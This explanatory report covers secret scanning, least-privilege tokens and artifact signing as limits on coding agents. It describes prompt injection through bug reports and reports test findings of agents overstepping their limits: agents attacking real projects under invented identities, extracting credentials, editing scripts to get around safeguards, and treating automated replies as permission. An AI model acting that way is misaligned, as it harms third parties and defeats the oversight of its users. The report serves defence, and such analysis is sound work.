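# Secret scanning, least-privilege tokens and artifact signing as limits on what coding agents can leak or ship

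## What can a coding agent leak or ship?

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Devin, is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and uses developer tools to complete a software task. Older programming assistants suggested a line or a function and left the developer to accept it, whereas an agent installs packages, runs a project's tests and sends its changes to shared servers. To do this, it needs some of the access a developer has. Through that access, passwords and keys can leak, and harmful code can get into software that other people install.

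Both problems are much older than coding agents, and so are the usual controls. Secret scanning automatically searches code, history or other text for strings that look like passwords or keys. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Signing attaches a cryptographic statement to finished software, so that whoever installs it can check where it came from and whether it has changed since.

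*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming. It concluded that risk rises with the authority an agent holds, and that most defences rely on the model's own judgement. Scanners, permissions and signature checks are appealing largely because they do not rely on that judgement, so they work the same way whether or not the agent is behaving well.

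### The path of one release

Suppose someone maintains a small JavaScript package that converts dates between formats. A user reports that it gets 29 February wrong, so the maintainer tells an agent to fix the bug and release a new version, then goes to lunch.

The agent starts work on a machine that already holds secrets, perhaps the maintainer's laptop. A secret is a string that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, an API key or a private key. Access tokens are especially important here. A service issues an access token to a person or program, and the token lets its holder act on that service within stated permissions. The laptop might hold one token for sending code to the project, another for publishing the package, and a cloud key left over from an unrelated job. Least privilege applies before the agent runs any commands. The agent should not be able to reach the cloud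 key, and the token for sending code should give access to only one project.

Next the agent reads the issue, which is the public bug report. It also reads the project's instruction files, the documentation of other packages and the error messages from its own attempts. All of this goes into the context window, the text that the model reads at one time, and Jha and colleagues point out that anything in it can affect every later action. This makes prompt injection possible, where someone places text where an agent will read it and writes it so that the agent takes it as an instruction. A bug report is a convenient place for such text because almost anyone can write one on an open project.

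The agent then edits a file and runs the tests. The tests run the project's own code and that of the packages it depends on, usually with all the access the agent has. If the agent installs a new package to help with the fix, it relies on someone else's package, just as the eventual users of the date package will, so any check on what may be installed should apply to the agent as well.

When the tests pass, the agent commits its work, which records a snapshot in the project's history, and pushes it, which copies that history to a repository on a code host such as GitHub. Secret scanning can run on the laptop before the commit or on the code host after the push. Push protection is stricter: the host refuses the push before it stores the secret. The timing matters because the history keeps old versions. If the agent commits a key and deletes it in the next commit, anyone who can read the repository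 can still read the key.

On many projects, a push or a new version tag starts a continuous integration (CI) workflow, a script that the code host runs automatically to test, build or release software. The workflow runs on another machine with its own credentials, which often include the right to publish. An agent without a publishing token may therefore still cause a release if it can change the workflow script or the code that the workflow builds, so least privilege has to cover the workflow as well as the agent.

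The workflow produces an artifact, the file that is shipped. Here it is a compressed package, but elsewhere it might be a container image or an application. At this step, the build system can attach a signed record of the repository, commit and workflow that produced the artifact. The workflow then uploads the artifact to a registry, a public store from which developers install packages, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. People install the new version from there, many without knowing it, because something they use depends indirectly on the date package. They or their tools can verify the signed record before running the code, but the signature offers no protection if nobody does.

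Jha and colleagues sort this kind of work into six levels of autonomy, L0 to L5, and single out L3 and L4 as the points where the security risks change. At L3 an agent begins to run commands, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At L4 the human stops approving each step and reviews only the outcome, and by then a flaw may already have reached shared systems. The levels describe how people use a tool, so the same agent would sit lower on the scale if the maintainer had approved each change.

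### A secret that gets out, and code that gets in

A leaked secret harms its owner first. The remedy is to revoke and replace it, since deleting the text doesn't remove copies that have already been made. Besides committing a secret, an agent could print a token into a build log, pack a configuration file into the artifact by mistake, or send a key in an ordinary web request. A scanner that inspects pushes will not detect any of these other leaks.

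Harmful code hurts the people who install it, and it is harder to clean up than a leaked secret. The maintainer can withdraw the bad version, but that does not undo what the code did on machines where it has already run. Secret scanning does not reliably catch malicious code, because the code need not contain a secret. Signing does not prevent leaks either, because an artifact with a valid signature can still contain a live password.

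Leaking secrets and shipping harmful code can each lead to the other. Someone who steals a publishing token can release harmful code under the maintainer's name, and that code can then collect tokens from the machines that run it.

### Careless agents and hijacked agents

A coding agent can leak a credential through carelessness, even when no attacker is involved. For example, it might need a key to run a test, write the key into a settings file, and then commit every file in the folder. The key falls into an attacker's hands only if one later finds it. Secret scanning suits this case well because nobody is trying to hide the string.

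OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often agents disclosed data they should not have in simulated workplace applications. The tests had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but there was always a safe way to finish the task. GPT-6 Astra disclosed data in 4.3% of the relevant cases, compared with 14.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a policy that told the models when to stop and ask the user lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 8.8% but made no visible difference to GPT-6 Astra's, which was 4.5%. The tests used deliberately difficult office and browser tasks, so they don't give a leak rate for coding.

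When a coding agent follows a prompt injection, such as one written into a bug report, the attacker gains control of the agent. The attacker can then use the agent's credentials through it without seeing them, but can copy them only if the agent can send them somewhere. A narrow token limits what the attacker can do in either case. So does a credential broker, a service that holds the real credential and makes approved requests on the agent's behalf, although the attacker can still misuse any request that the broker approves.

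Models have become much harder to hijack. OpenAI reports that, on its internal tests, resistance to instructions hidden in third-party content rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, which still leaves about one failure in 480 attempts. If attempts were independent, which real ones are probably not, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 330 tries, and posting bug reports takes little effort. The security company Gray Swan ran a harsher test for OpenAI with 1,810 attacks picked from its public contests. The attacks covered coding and other computer work, and with 15 attempts per scenario, their estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. A maintainer whose agent reads text from strangers all day should therefore still plan for an attack to succeed.

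### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also go beyond its task without an outsider controlling it or holding its credentials. It uses its legitimate access for something nobody asked for, and it may acquire more access, for instance by opening new accounts. The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise from July 2026 in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI ran it 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the bounds of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17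 of them and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

It would be a mistake to treat the ten runs in 122, about 8%, as a rate of misbehaviour. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. That agent also left accounts and notes in public, which later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds in its account of the tests that AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated network, but the agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet. The faulty prompt does not explain every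 case, since AISI says that in some runs the agent behaved this way even with the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled classifiers. That seems a fair criticism of the test. It also supports least privilege, since the agents could not have reached the project if they had been allowed to connect only to the download sites they needed. Instead, one person's suspicion stopped the code, and AISI concedes that the margin was narrow in several cases.

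AISI then rebuilt the situation as a simulation, in which other language models made up the reply to every command and the agent could not reach any real system. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used 100 scenarios and ran each five times. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. In each scenario, the agent had a hard hacking challenge with a stated target, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Most runs opened with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The summary did not suggest attacking anyone else's software.

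The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again with its cyber classifiers off, carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. These percentages count runs in which the agent tried to deliver harmful code to a project, including some in which the simulated maintainer rejected the code. Other runs stalled earlier, often at a simulated CAPTCHA, so Souly and colleagues regard the figures as a lower bound for these scenarios.

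On the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks from Astra in early testing, Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 runs in 50 to 4 in 49, so clear instructions evidently prevent many attacks but not all. An approval step offers little protection if a script gives the approval. On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, and each time an automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission, sometimes after reasoning that no human had sent it.

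These results don't measure how likely an agent fixing a date bug is to attack a stranger's project. The agents were doing hacking exercises with safeguards off, on tasks that looked close to impossible, and a model had written the scenarios from guidance on what tends to elicit the behaviour. Astra also sometimes noticed that its surroundings were simulated and gave that as a reason to go ahead. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the increase from one model to the next. But they are wary of taking that reason at face value, because Astra also claimed to see flaws in the simulation that weren't there. In one case it called a file fingerprint fake because it supposedly had 63 characters, when it actually had the correct 64.

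OpenAI's figures for more ordinary work are far lower. It simulated Astra's deployment on coding tasks from its own staff and labelled the results for misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from Socket, a company that sells software supply-chain security, reports 34 of the more serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or roughly one in 1,600, against 73 for Sol. OpenAI was grading its own model, and a simulation can miss things, but these tasks are much closer to the release task than a hacking contest is. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard. Socket also notes that Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, though fewer overall.

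OpenAI and AISI disagree about whether Sol or Astra behaves better. OpenAI planted forbidden shortcuts in the testing equipment around some very difficult hacking problems, and Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs while Astra never did. AISI also used very difficult hacking problems but found that Astra behaved worse. The results may differ because OpenAI's temptation was inside the test equipment while AISI's was in other people's software, but neither set of results settles the question. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks on two planted services is weak evidence about other tasks.

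An agent's inclination to get past a limit is also separate from its skill at doing so. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. This test also ran with the models' safeguards off, and no human defenders were watching. Still, an agent that capable could probably get past a limit that exists only in a settings file it can edit, so the service the agent connects to has to enforce the limit.

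### A machine that is already infected

The remaining cause is malicious software already on the maintainer's laptop, perhaps from a recently installed package. This software can read the stored tokens directly, change the agent's instructions, or alter files after the agent has finished with them. The attacker then controls both the agent and its credentials, even if the agent does exactly what the maintainer asked.

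Scanning the push does not help against this kind of theft, because the thief has no reason to put the stolen token in the maintainer's repository. A signature may not help either if the harmful change went in before the build, because the build system will sign it along with everything else, and the signed record will correctly name the repository and commit. Least privilege helps more, but only by limiting the damage. The thief cannot take a publishing token that was never on the laptop, and a token that expires within the hour is much less useful than one that works for a year.

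## How does secret scanning recognise a credential?

Suppose the agent fixing the date package commits a settings file by mistake. The file contains a cloud key, a database password set to "password", and the 40-character identifier of an earlier commit. The first two are secrets and the identifier is harmless, but a scanner has to tell them apart using only the text of the file.

GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) distinguishes provider secrets, which a particular service issues, from generic secrets such as passwords, private keys and database connection strings. The cloud key is a provider secret and fairly easy to find, while the password is a generic secret and much harder to find.

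### Fixed patterns

Many services give their keys a recognisable format. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) points out that every Amazon access key ID starts with AKIA and every Google API key with AIza. A scanner searches for these formats with regular expressions, which are compact descriptions of text patterns, such as a prefix followed by a certain number of letters and digits. The prefix doesn't make the key easier to guess, because the rest is still random. Some keys also contain a checksum, a few characters computed from the others. The scanner can repeat the calculation and discard a string whose checksum doesn't match, such as a made-up example in a manual, without contacting the service.

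Meli and colleagues looked at about 50 widely used services and created ten sets of credentials on each high-risk one to see whether the keys had a distinct format. They found patterns for 15 types of API key and four types of private key. They left out passwords, which can be almost any string. Amazon's keys are only partly recognisable, since the access key ID comes with a second, secret part that has no prefix, so a scanner has to identify that part by its position near the ID.

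Prefixes aren't always unique either. DeepSeek's keys and OpenAI's older ones both begin with "sk-". To avoid false alarms, people who write scanning rules often add conditions, such as requiring the service's name to appear nearby or the key to stand apart from other letters and digits.

*Secrets Story* (2025), by the security company Semgrep, reports hundreds of working keys in public GitHub code that such conditions exclude. Some people had accidentally pasted a GitHub token into the middle of a word in a comment. Others had labelled a DeepSeek key as an OpenAI key, probably because developers often use OpenAI's software library to call DeepSeek. None of the other scanners Semgrep tried detected the GitHub tokens in its collection. Semgrep sells a competing scanner and went looking for cases that the usual rules would miss, so its result shows that a gap exists but not how large it is.

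### Randomness

If a secret has no known shape, a scanner can check how random it looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the fraction of the string that a given character makes up, and the sum includes each distinct character once. In "password", the letter s fills two of the eight places, so its p is 0.25 and it contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits. Each of the other six letters fills one place and contributes 0.125 × 3 = 0.375 bits, or 2.25 for all six. The total is 2.75 bits per character. In a string of 20 different characters, every p is 1/20 and the entropy is log₂ 20, or 4.32.

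A scanner then needs a threshold. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, set it at 3.8 bits per character in a defence that keeps agents from sending confidential values out of a project. At that threshold, entropy alone misses "password" and flags the 20-character string. Their system therefore also treats a value as confidential if its name in the settings file contains a word such as PASSWORD or TOKEN.

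Short secrets score low even when they are completely random. A string can't score higher than the base-2 logarithm of its length, so it needs at least 14 different characters to reach 3.8. A 12-character password from a password manager can't score above 3.58, even if it is very hard to guess.

Commit identifiers cause the opposite problem, false alarms. Git, the version-control system that GitHub hosts, identifies each commit by a hash, a fingerprint of 40 characters drawn from a set of 16 (the digits and the letters a to f). If all 16 appeared equally often, the hash would score 4 bits. In a string of 40 characters, some always appear more often than others, so a typical commit hash scores about 3.7, and a minority exceed the threshold of 3.8 and are flagged. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would flag most commit hashes. No threshold would solve this, because many real keys use the same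 16 characters and have the same spread of scores.

Software projects contain many strings like this. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) used SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 possible secrets from 818 public repositories, each labelled by hand. About two thirds of these fell into a leftover category of random strings and identifiers, including commit hashes, and over 99% of that category were not secrets.

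Entropy is therefore usually a secondary check. Meli and colleagues used it after pattern matching, along with filters for ordinary words and obvious sequences, to remove strings that were unlikely to be real keys. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) studies an open-source scanner with 43 fixed patterns and a single entropy check, which applies only to strings that match none of the patterns.

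### The surrounding code

A person would recognise the database password in the settings file from the name beside it, and would dismiss the hash because the line refers to a commit. Scanners that use classifiers or language models also take this surrounding text into account.

Help Net Security's *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (2026) describes how GitHub now recognises credentials. Regular expressions first pick out anything that resembles a credential. ModernBERT, a small language model that GitHub trained further for this task, then receives each candidate with its file path, suspected type, variable names and nearby text, and scores how likely it is to be a real secret. If the score is above a threshold, GitHub raises an alert or blocks the push. The training data included many strings that fit a pattern but were not usable credentials, such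 as checksums, public keys and sample values from documentation.

GitHub had earlier used a large language model for this. According to GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, the useful evidence is what the program does with a value, such as passing it to a database or putting it in the header that authenticates a web request. GitHub found that a few such details from the same file were usually enough to tell whether the value was a credential, and that including whole files added noise and cost.

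ModernBERT scores only the strings that the regular expressions pass to it, so it never scores a password in a form they don't match. A large language model can assess the wrong string. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes cases in which a value near the flagged one had a more suspicious name, and the model gave a plausible explanation about that value instead.

### A live check

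The scanner can also send a suspected key to the service that issued it to see whether the service accepts it. GitHub does this for some Amazon, Google and Slack tokens, among others, so that owners can deal with the working ones first. Truffle Security, another scanning company, counted only keys that passed such a test when it searched a public dataset of GitHub code. Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue* reports that the company found 543,699 keys that still worked.

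A key that passes the test isn't necessarily sensitive. Truffle Security excluded more than three million Google keys from its search because they gave access only to services such as Maps, and it does not regard those keys as secrets. A working database password may fail the test because it works only inside a company's network, where the scanner can't try it. If two services use the same prefix, the scanner may also send a working key to the wrong one. That risk is one reason for the conditions that Semgrep found too strict.

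### Why many alerts are false

Recall and precision describe a detector's accuracy. Recall is the share of real secrets it finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real. A detector that flagged every string would have perfect recall, but it would be useless because almost all of its alerts would be false.

Precision depends heavily on how rare secrets are. In an invented example, a company scans 10,000 commits, of which 100 contain a secret, using a detector that has 80% recall and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean commits. The detector finds 80 of the 100 secrets but also flags 198 of the 9,900 clean commits, so only 80 of its 278 alerts, or 29%, are real. Finding every secret would raise precision to only 34%, while halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 45%.

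The same detector would have high precision on a test with equal numbers of secrets and harmless strings. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 1,500 of each. On that set, the invented detector would raise 1,200 true alerts and 30 false ones, a precision of 98%. Precision on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to the alerts a maintainer will see in practice.

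False alerts also lead to missed secrets, since people stop reading the alerts. Basak and colleagues cite two security researchers' warning that enough false positives can produce "100 percent false negatives" because people abandon the tool.

### What the measurements show

Meli and colleagues' study is still a useful starting point. For nearly six months in 2017 and 2018, they searched GitHub every half hour for newly pushed files that might contain a key, and they estimate that they covered 99% of the files matching their search terms. That figure, the study's best known, measures how completely they collected files. It shouldn't be read as a scanner's recall for all secrets, because they deliberately looked only for keys with a distinctive shape. Some of the keys they counted as valid were also harmless, such as a private key that exists only to test encryption software.

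Basak and colleagues compared nine scanners on SecretBench, which contains 15,084 real secrets. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, 75%, followed by the open-source tool Gitleaks at 46% and an unnamed commercial product at 25%. Gitleaks had the highest recall, 88%, ahead of SpectralOps at 67% and TruffleHog at 52%. Loose patterns and poor use of entropy caused many of the false alerts. The tools missed secrets because they had faulty patterns, lacked the necessary rules or skipped certain file types.

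Those recall figures are probably too high for the kind of settings file in the example. SecretBench includes only candidates that matched at least one of 761 regular expressions, so missing any other secret doesn't lower a scanner's measured recall. Only 150 of the real secrets are passwords. The scanners have also changed considerably since 2023.

Later work suggests that context mainly improves precision. *Secret Breach Prevention in Software Issue Reports* (2024) tested detectors on 54,148 strings from public bug reports, of which 5,881 were real secrets. It found that patterns and entropy caught most of the secrets but raised many false alarms. Small language models did much better, with an F1 score of 92.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. About one candidate in nine was real in this test, a much higher proportion than one commit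 in a hundred.

On the same public code, GitHub's ModernBERT pipeline had 13% higher precision and 19% higher recall than the large language model it replaced, and cost over 98% less to run. These figures are relative to GitHub's own earlier system, so they don't show what share of the new system's alerts is still false. In an experiment with customers, GitHub found that acceptance of alerts rose by 11.5%, after adjusting for owners who close large batches at once. Acceptance is an indirect measure, and GitHub warns that a closed alert may mean that the credential has already been replaced, or that somebody closed it to get on with their work.

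GitHub's earlier trials show why a drop in false positives has to be reported together with recall, the share of real secrets detected. One version of the large language model removed 75.76% of a set of alerts that customers had confirmed to be false. A system that suppressed every alert would have scored 100% on that set, so the result needs a separate check on real secrets. In a later trial, GitHub rejected any change that lowered recall beyond a preset limit. It reports 95% fewer false positives on a stored dataset under that rule, but does not give the limit.

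*Lean and Mean*, from the security company Wiz, reports 86% precision and 82% recall for Wiz's own small model. It would be unwise to rank these figures against the other results, because the tests count matches differently. Basak and colleagues counted whole strings and accepted approximate matches, while *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes a test that counts either exact stretches of text or tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. A company choosing a scanner would learn more by running it on a sample of its own repositories.

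### Where the scan runs

A scanner's accuracy matters less if the agent can avoid the scan, or if the scan comes after the secret is already public.

| Where the scan runs | What it can still achieve | Who can skip or override it |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's session | Keep the secret out of the commit | The agent, if the scan runs only on request |
| On the developer's machine, before the commit | Keep the secret out of the project's history | Anyone who controls the local Git settings, often including the agent |
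| On the code host, at the push | Keep the secret off the host | The developer, usually by giving a reason; administrators choose what it blocks |
| On the code host, over stored history | Tell the owner to replace the secret | Whoever handles the alerts can dismiss them |
| At the issuer, after publication | Make the secret useless | The issuer decides whether to revoke it |

Agents can reach GitHub's scanner through its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which lets them call GitHub functions as tools. The scan went into public preview in March 2026, and GitHub (2026) made it generally available in May for repositories with its paid Secret Protection product. When a user asks for a scan, the agent sends its changes to GitHub's scanning engine and gets back the location of each suspected secret. The scan now follows the repository's push protection settings, but nothing forces the agent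 to run it. A maintainer can ask for it in the project's instruction file, but the agent may fail to follow that instruction, or an attacker who has hijacked the agent may have told it to skip the scan. GitHub has since added secret scanning to the security review in Copilot, its own assistant.

Since August 2025, GitHub has automatically scanned everything that agents send to public repositories through its hosted MCP server, and it blocks any call that contains a secret (GitHub, 2025). This is meant to stop an agent from, for example, pasting a token into a public comment after following instructions in a bug report. Users can override the block unless they have turned off push protection for their account. The check doesn't cover comments that an agent posts by another route.

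Git can automatically run a script called a hook before a commit, and the hook may contain a scanner. But the hook is a file on the machine where the agent works, so an agent with enough access can edit or delete it. Git also has an option to skip it. Shah and Kathrotia's defence makes the hooks folder read-only for the agent, which prevents it from editing the hook but not from skipping it.

Push protection runs on GitHub's servers, where the agent can't edit it. GitHub applies it by default to public repositories. When it blocks a push, developers get instructions to remove the secret from the commits or ask to bypass the block, according to Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection*. This gives a careless agent a chance to correct the mistake.

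GitHub deliberately left a weakness in push protection by letting developers bypass it. When GitHub introduced the feature, The Stack (2022) reported that a developer could push anyway by calling the string a false positive, a test case or a real secret to fix later. An agent that can act in the developer's account may be able to give such a reason itself, so it should not have that permission. Since 2025, administrators have been able to choose which patterns block a push across an organisation (GitHub, *Configuring which secret scanning patterns are included in push protection*, 2025).

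Push protection has traditionally covered only highly recognisable secrets, because a false block stops work immediately, while a false alert after the push takes somebody a few minutes to deal with later. At the precision in the invented example, most blocks would be false. This narrow coverage lets many real secrets through. Truffle Security found that the default settings miss database connection strings, private keys and Google keys. GitGuardian (2024), which sells a competing product, adds that push protection can miss secrets in very large pushes.

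Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026) reports, from GitHub's own figures, that push protection blocks about 30% of newly detected secrets before they enter a repository's history. GitHub finds the other 70% only afterwards. The share of all secrets that it blocks must be lower, because these figures exclude secrets that GitHub never detects.

The ModernBERT classifier could narrow this gap because it checks a batch of candidates in under two milliseconds, fast enough to run during a push. GitHub expects it to more than double the number of secrets that push protection can stop, including passwords with no recognisable pattern. In early October 2026 the classifier was still in private preview, and GitHub planned to release it to paying organisations later that month. A maintainer shouldn't assume that the free default would catch the database password.

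Scans of stored history find secrets that earlier checks missed and old ones committed before a pattern for them existed. GitLab's *Secrets schützen* (2026) recommends another scan in the CI workflow, before a change is merged into the main branch. By this stage the main problem is dealing with the alerts. GitHub took nine months to clear more than 20,000 alerts across 15,000 of its own repositories. According to Help Net Security, owners take about 40 days on average to revoke an exposed secret by hand, and about one in five secrets stays valid for more than 90 days.

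Automatic revocation can be much faster. GitHub forwards secrets it finds in public code to participating issuers, and some cancel the credential at once. Others leave the decision to the customer. For example, the Chinese cloud provider JD Cloud told GitHub that it would email the owner and leave the token unchanged. One reason for caution is that revoking a key also cuts off any legitimate program that still uses it.

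## How often do agents leak secrets, and which leaks does scanning miss?

Most of the public figures come from the scanning company GitGuardian, which monitors public commits on GitHub. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public commits made in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a leak rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits.

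The 34% growth in the total is weaker evidence about agents than it seems, because public commits grew even faster, by 43% to 1.94 billion, and the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The 34% also depends on a recount of the 2024 total, which GitGuardian originally put at 23.77 million, a figure that *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) still cites. GitGuardian has since improved its filter for false alarms, rescanned commits back to 2021 and lowered the 2024 total to about 21 million. The recount is the fairer basis for comparison because it applies the same filter to both years. The total is still an estimate, since changing the filter moved it by more than two million. It includes keys that no longer work and leaves out any that GitGuardian's detectors don't recognise.

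### Does Claude Code leak twice as often?

GitGuardian counted a commit as AI-assisted if an agent's bot account made it or if the commit message contained a "Co-Authored-By" line with the email address of a known AI tool. The Claude Code figures depend on those lines. Developers can delete the line, and the commit then looks like human work.

Counts of AI-assisted commits vary widely with the method. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched for four kinds of label in 5,682 repositories behind heavily used packages, and found them in 4.13% of commits from the first half of 2026. The analyst firm RedMonk searched for two kinds in fifteen large projects over the same months and found them in under 1%. The choice of projects probably explains some of the difference, but both counts are minimums because they miss unlabelled commits. Those commits could bias GitGuardian's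 comparison of leak rates in either direction. If agents do leak more than humans, counting their unlabelled commits as human raises the human rate and hides part of the gap. But the gap will look too large if careless users are more likely to leave the label on.

Even with perfect labels, the comparison wouldn't show that the agent caused the extra leaks, because developers chose whether to use it and for what. More than half of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. Newcomers may be more likely both to rely on an agent and to paste a key into their code. Developers may also give agents more of the work that connects a program to outside services, which requires keys.

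Commit size matters too. From April 2025, Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines as the others. If every line were equally likely to contain a secret, those commits would leak about twice as often, which is roughly the gap GitGuardian found.

The gap also varied widely within the year. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, effectively the same as the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. That may be right, but monthly Claude Code commits also grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so most of the users at the end of the year were different people. GitGuardian reports in one passage that commit sizes had also evened out by then, but in another that Claude Code's commits remained larger.

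The yearly rate of 3.2% is hard to reconcile with the monthly rates. The highest month was 3.1%, and a yearly average can't be higher than that. It should have been well below 3.1%, because December accounted for more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits and had a rate of only 1.3%. GitGuardian must have calculated the yearly and monthly rates differently. It describes the 1.5% baseline as the share of commits that contain a secret, but dividing all the secrets by all the commits gives almost the same number, 1.48%. The baseline may therefore be the number of secrets per commit, which would count a commit with several secrets more than once.

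The press tended to drop these details. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* applies the result to all assistants in its headline, although the figure covers only one product. GitGuardian does the same on the study's download page, but in its own summary it warns against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", since developers decide what to accept and push.

### Independent measurements

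Two academic studies used AIDev, a public collection of coding agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review before merging. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched the code added in 8,933 pull requests for patterns that suggest a hardcoded credential. These patterns appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of those by people working in the same projects, the opposite of GitGuardian's result.

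The rate differed widely between products, at 0.5% for Codex and Cursor and 3.3% for Claude Code. But Claude Code's rate represents only eight of 241 pull requests, so its difference from the human rate could easily be due to chance. Claude Code's pull requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people. Kraishan counted pattern matches without confirming that they were secrets, so a dummy password in a test would count. His data cover projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) and end in July 2025, before the decline that GitGuardian observed.

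In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) looked more closely at who had added each secret. They took 4,022 agent pull requests that changed sensitive files, such as build settings and shell scripts, and had two language models flag possible security problems. Sakib and colleagues then labelled 272 suspected secrets and judged 74 to be genuine. People had added 50 of those (67.6%) and agents the other 24. This shows that when an agent's pull request leaks a secret, a person has often added it. It doesn't show that people leak secrets more often than agents, because it doesn't account for how much of the code each wrote.

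Human reviewers and automated tools together reported only 14 of these 74 secrets before the code was merged, and missed the other 60 (81.1%). The 14 reports came from seven tools, with no more than four from any one tool. Projects enable different tools, so these numbers can't be used to rank them. But the miss rate suggests that maintainers shouldn't count on review to find a key that the scanner let through.

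The leak rate for coding agents seems to vary with the product, the size of the change and the person using the agent. GitGuardian's monthly figures also suggest that a rate measured in mid-2025 was out of date by the end of the year.

### More commits and more credentials

The number of leaks also depends on how much code people and agents produce. Suppose a company's developers make 10,000 commits a year and 1.5% of them leak a secret, which gives 150 leaks. The year after the company adopts agents, it has 20,000 commits and a leak rate of 3.2%. That gives 640 leaks, more than four times as many. If the agents had been as careful as people and the rate had stayed at 1.5%, the extra commits would still have doubled the leaks to 300, giving the security team twice as many keys to replace. To get back to 150 leaks, the company would have to cut the rate to 0.75%, half of what it was before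 agents.

Agents also need credentials of their own. Many connect to outside services through MCP, using a configuration file that lists these services and often how to log in to them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that make these connections. The analysis found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

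GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. It partly blames the official setup guides, many of which tell users to put the key directly in the file. A person who follows such a guide and later commits the file leaks the key even if the agent does nothing. These leaks are easy for a scanner to find because the keys are in the repository in plain text.

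### Leaks outside the repository

Jha and colleagues point out that current defences can miss leaks that are never committed. Repository scanners examine stored files, but an agent can leak a secret through temporary output that nobody keeps in a form a scanner could check.

Terminal output is the clearest example. Suppose the agent working on the date package runs a test that fails and prints all its settings, including a token. If a developer ran the test, the token would appear on one screen, but when an agent runs it, the surrounding software copies the output into the model's context window. Unless the model runs locally, the next request sends the token to the model provider. The token also stays in the context, where an attacker can try to extract it later through prompt injection.

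Two studies disagree about how often agent skills leak secrets. A skill is an add-on that gives an agent instructions and often code to run. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills from one marketplace, partly by running suspicious ones with fake credentials. It found leaks in 520 skills (3.1%), including 83 that were malicious by design. Among the accidental flaws, 73.5% came from statements that print information for debugging.

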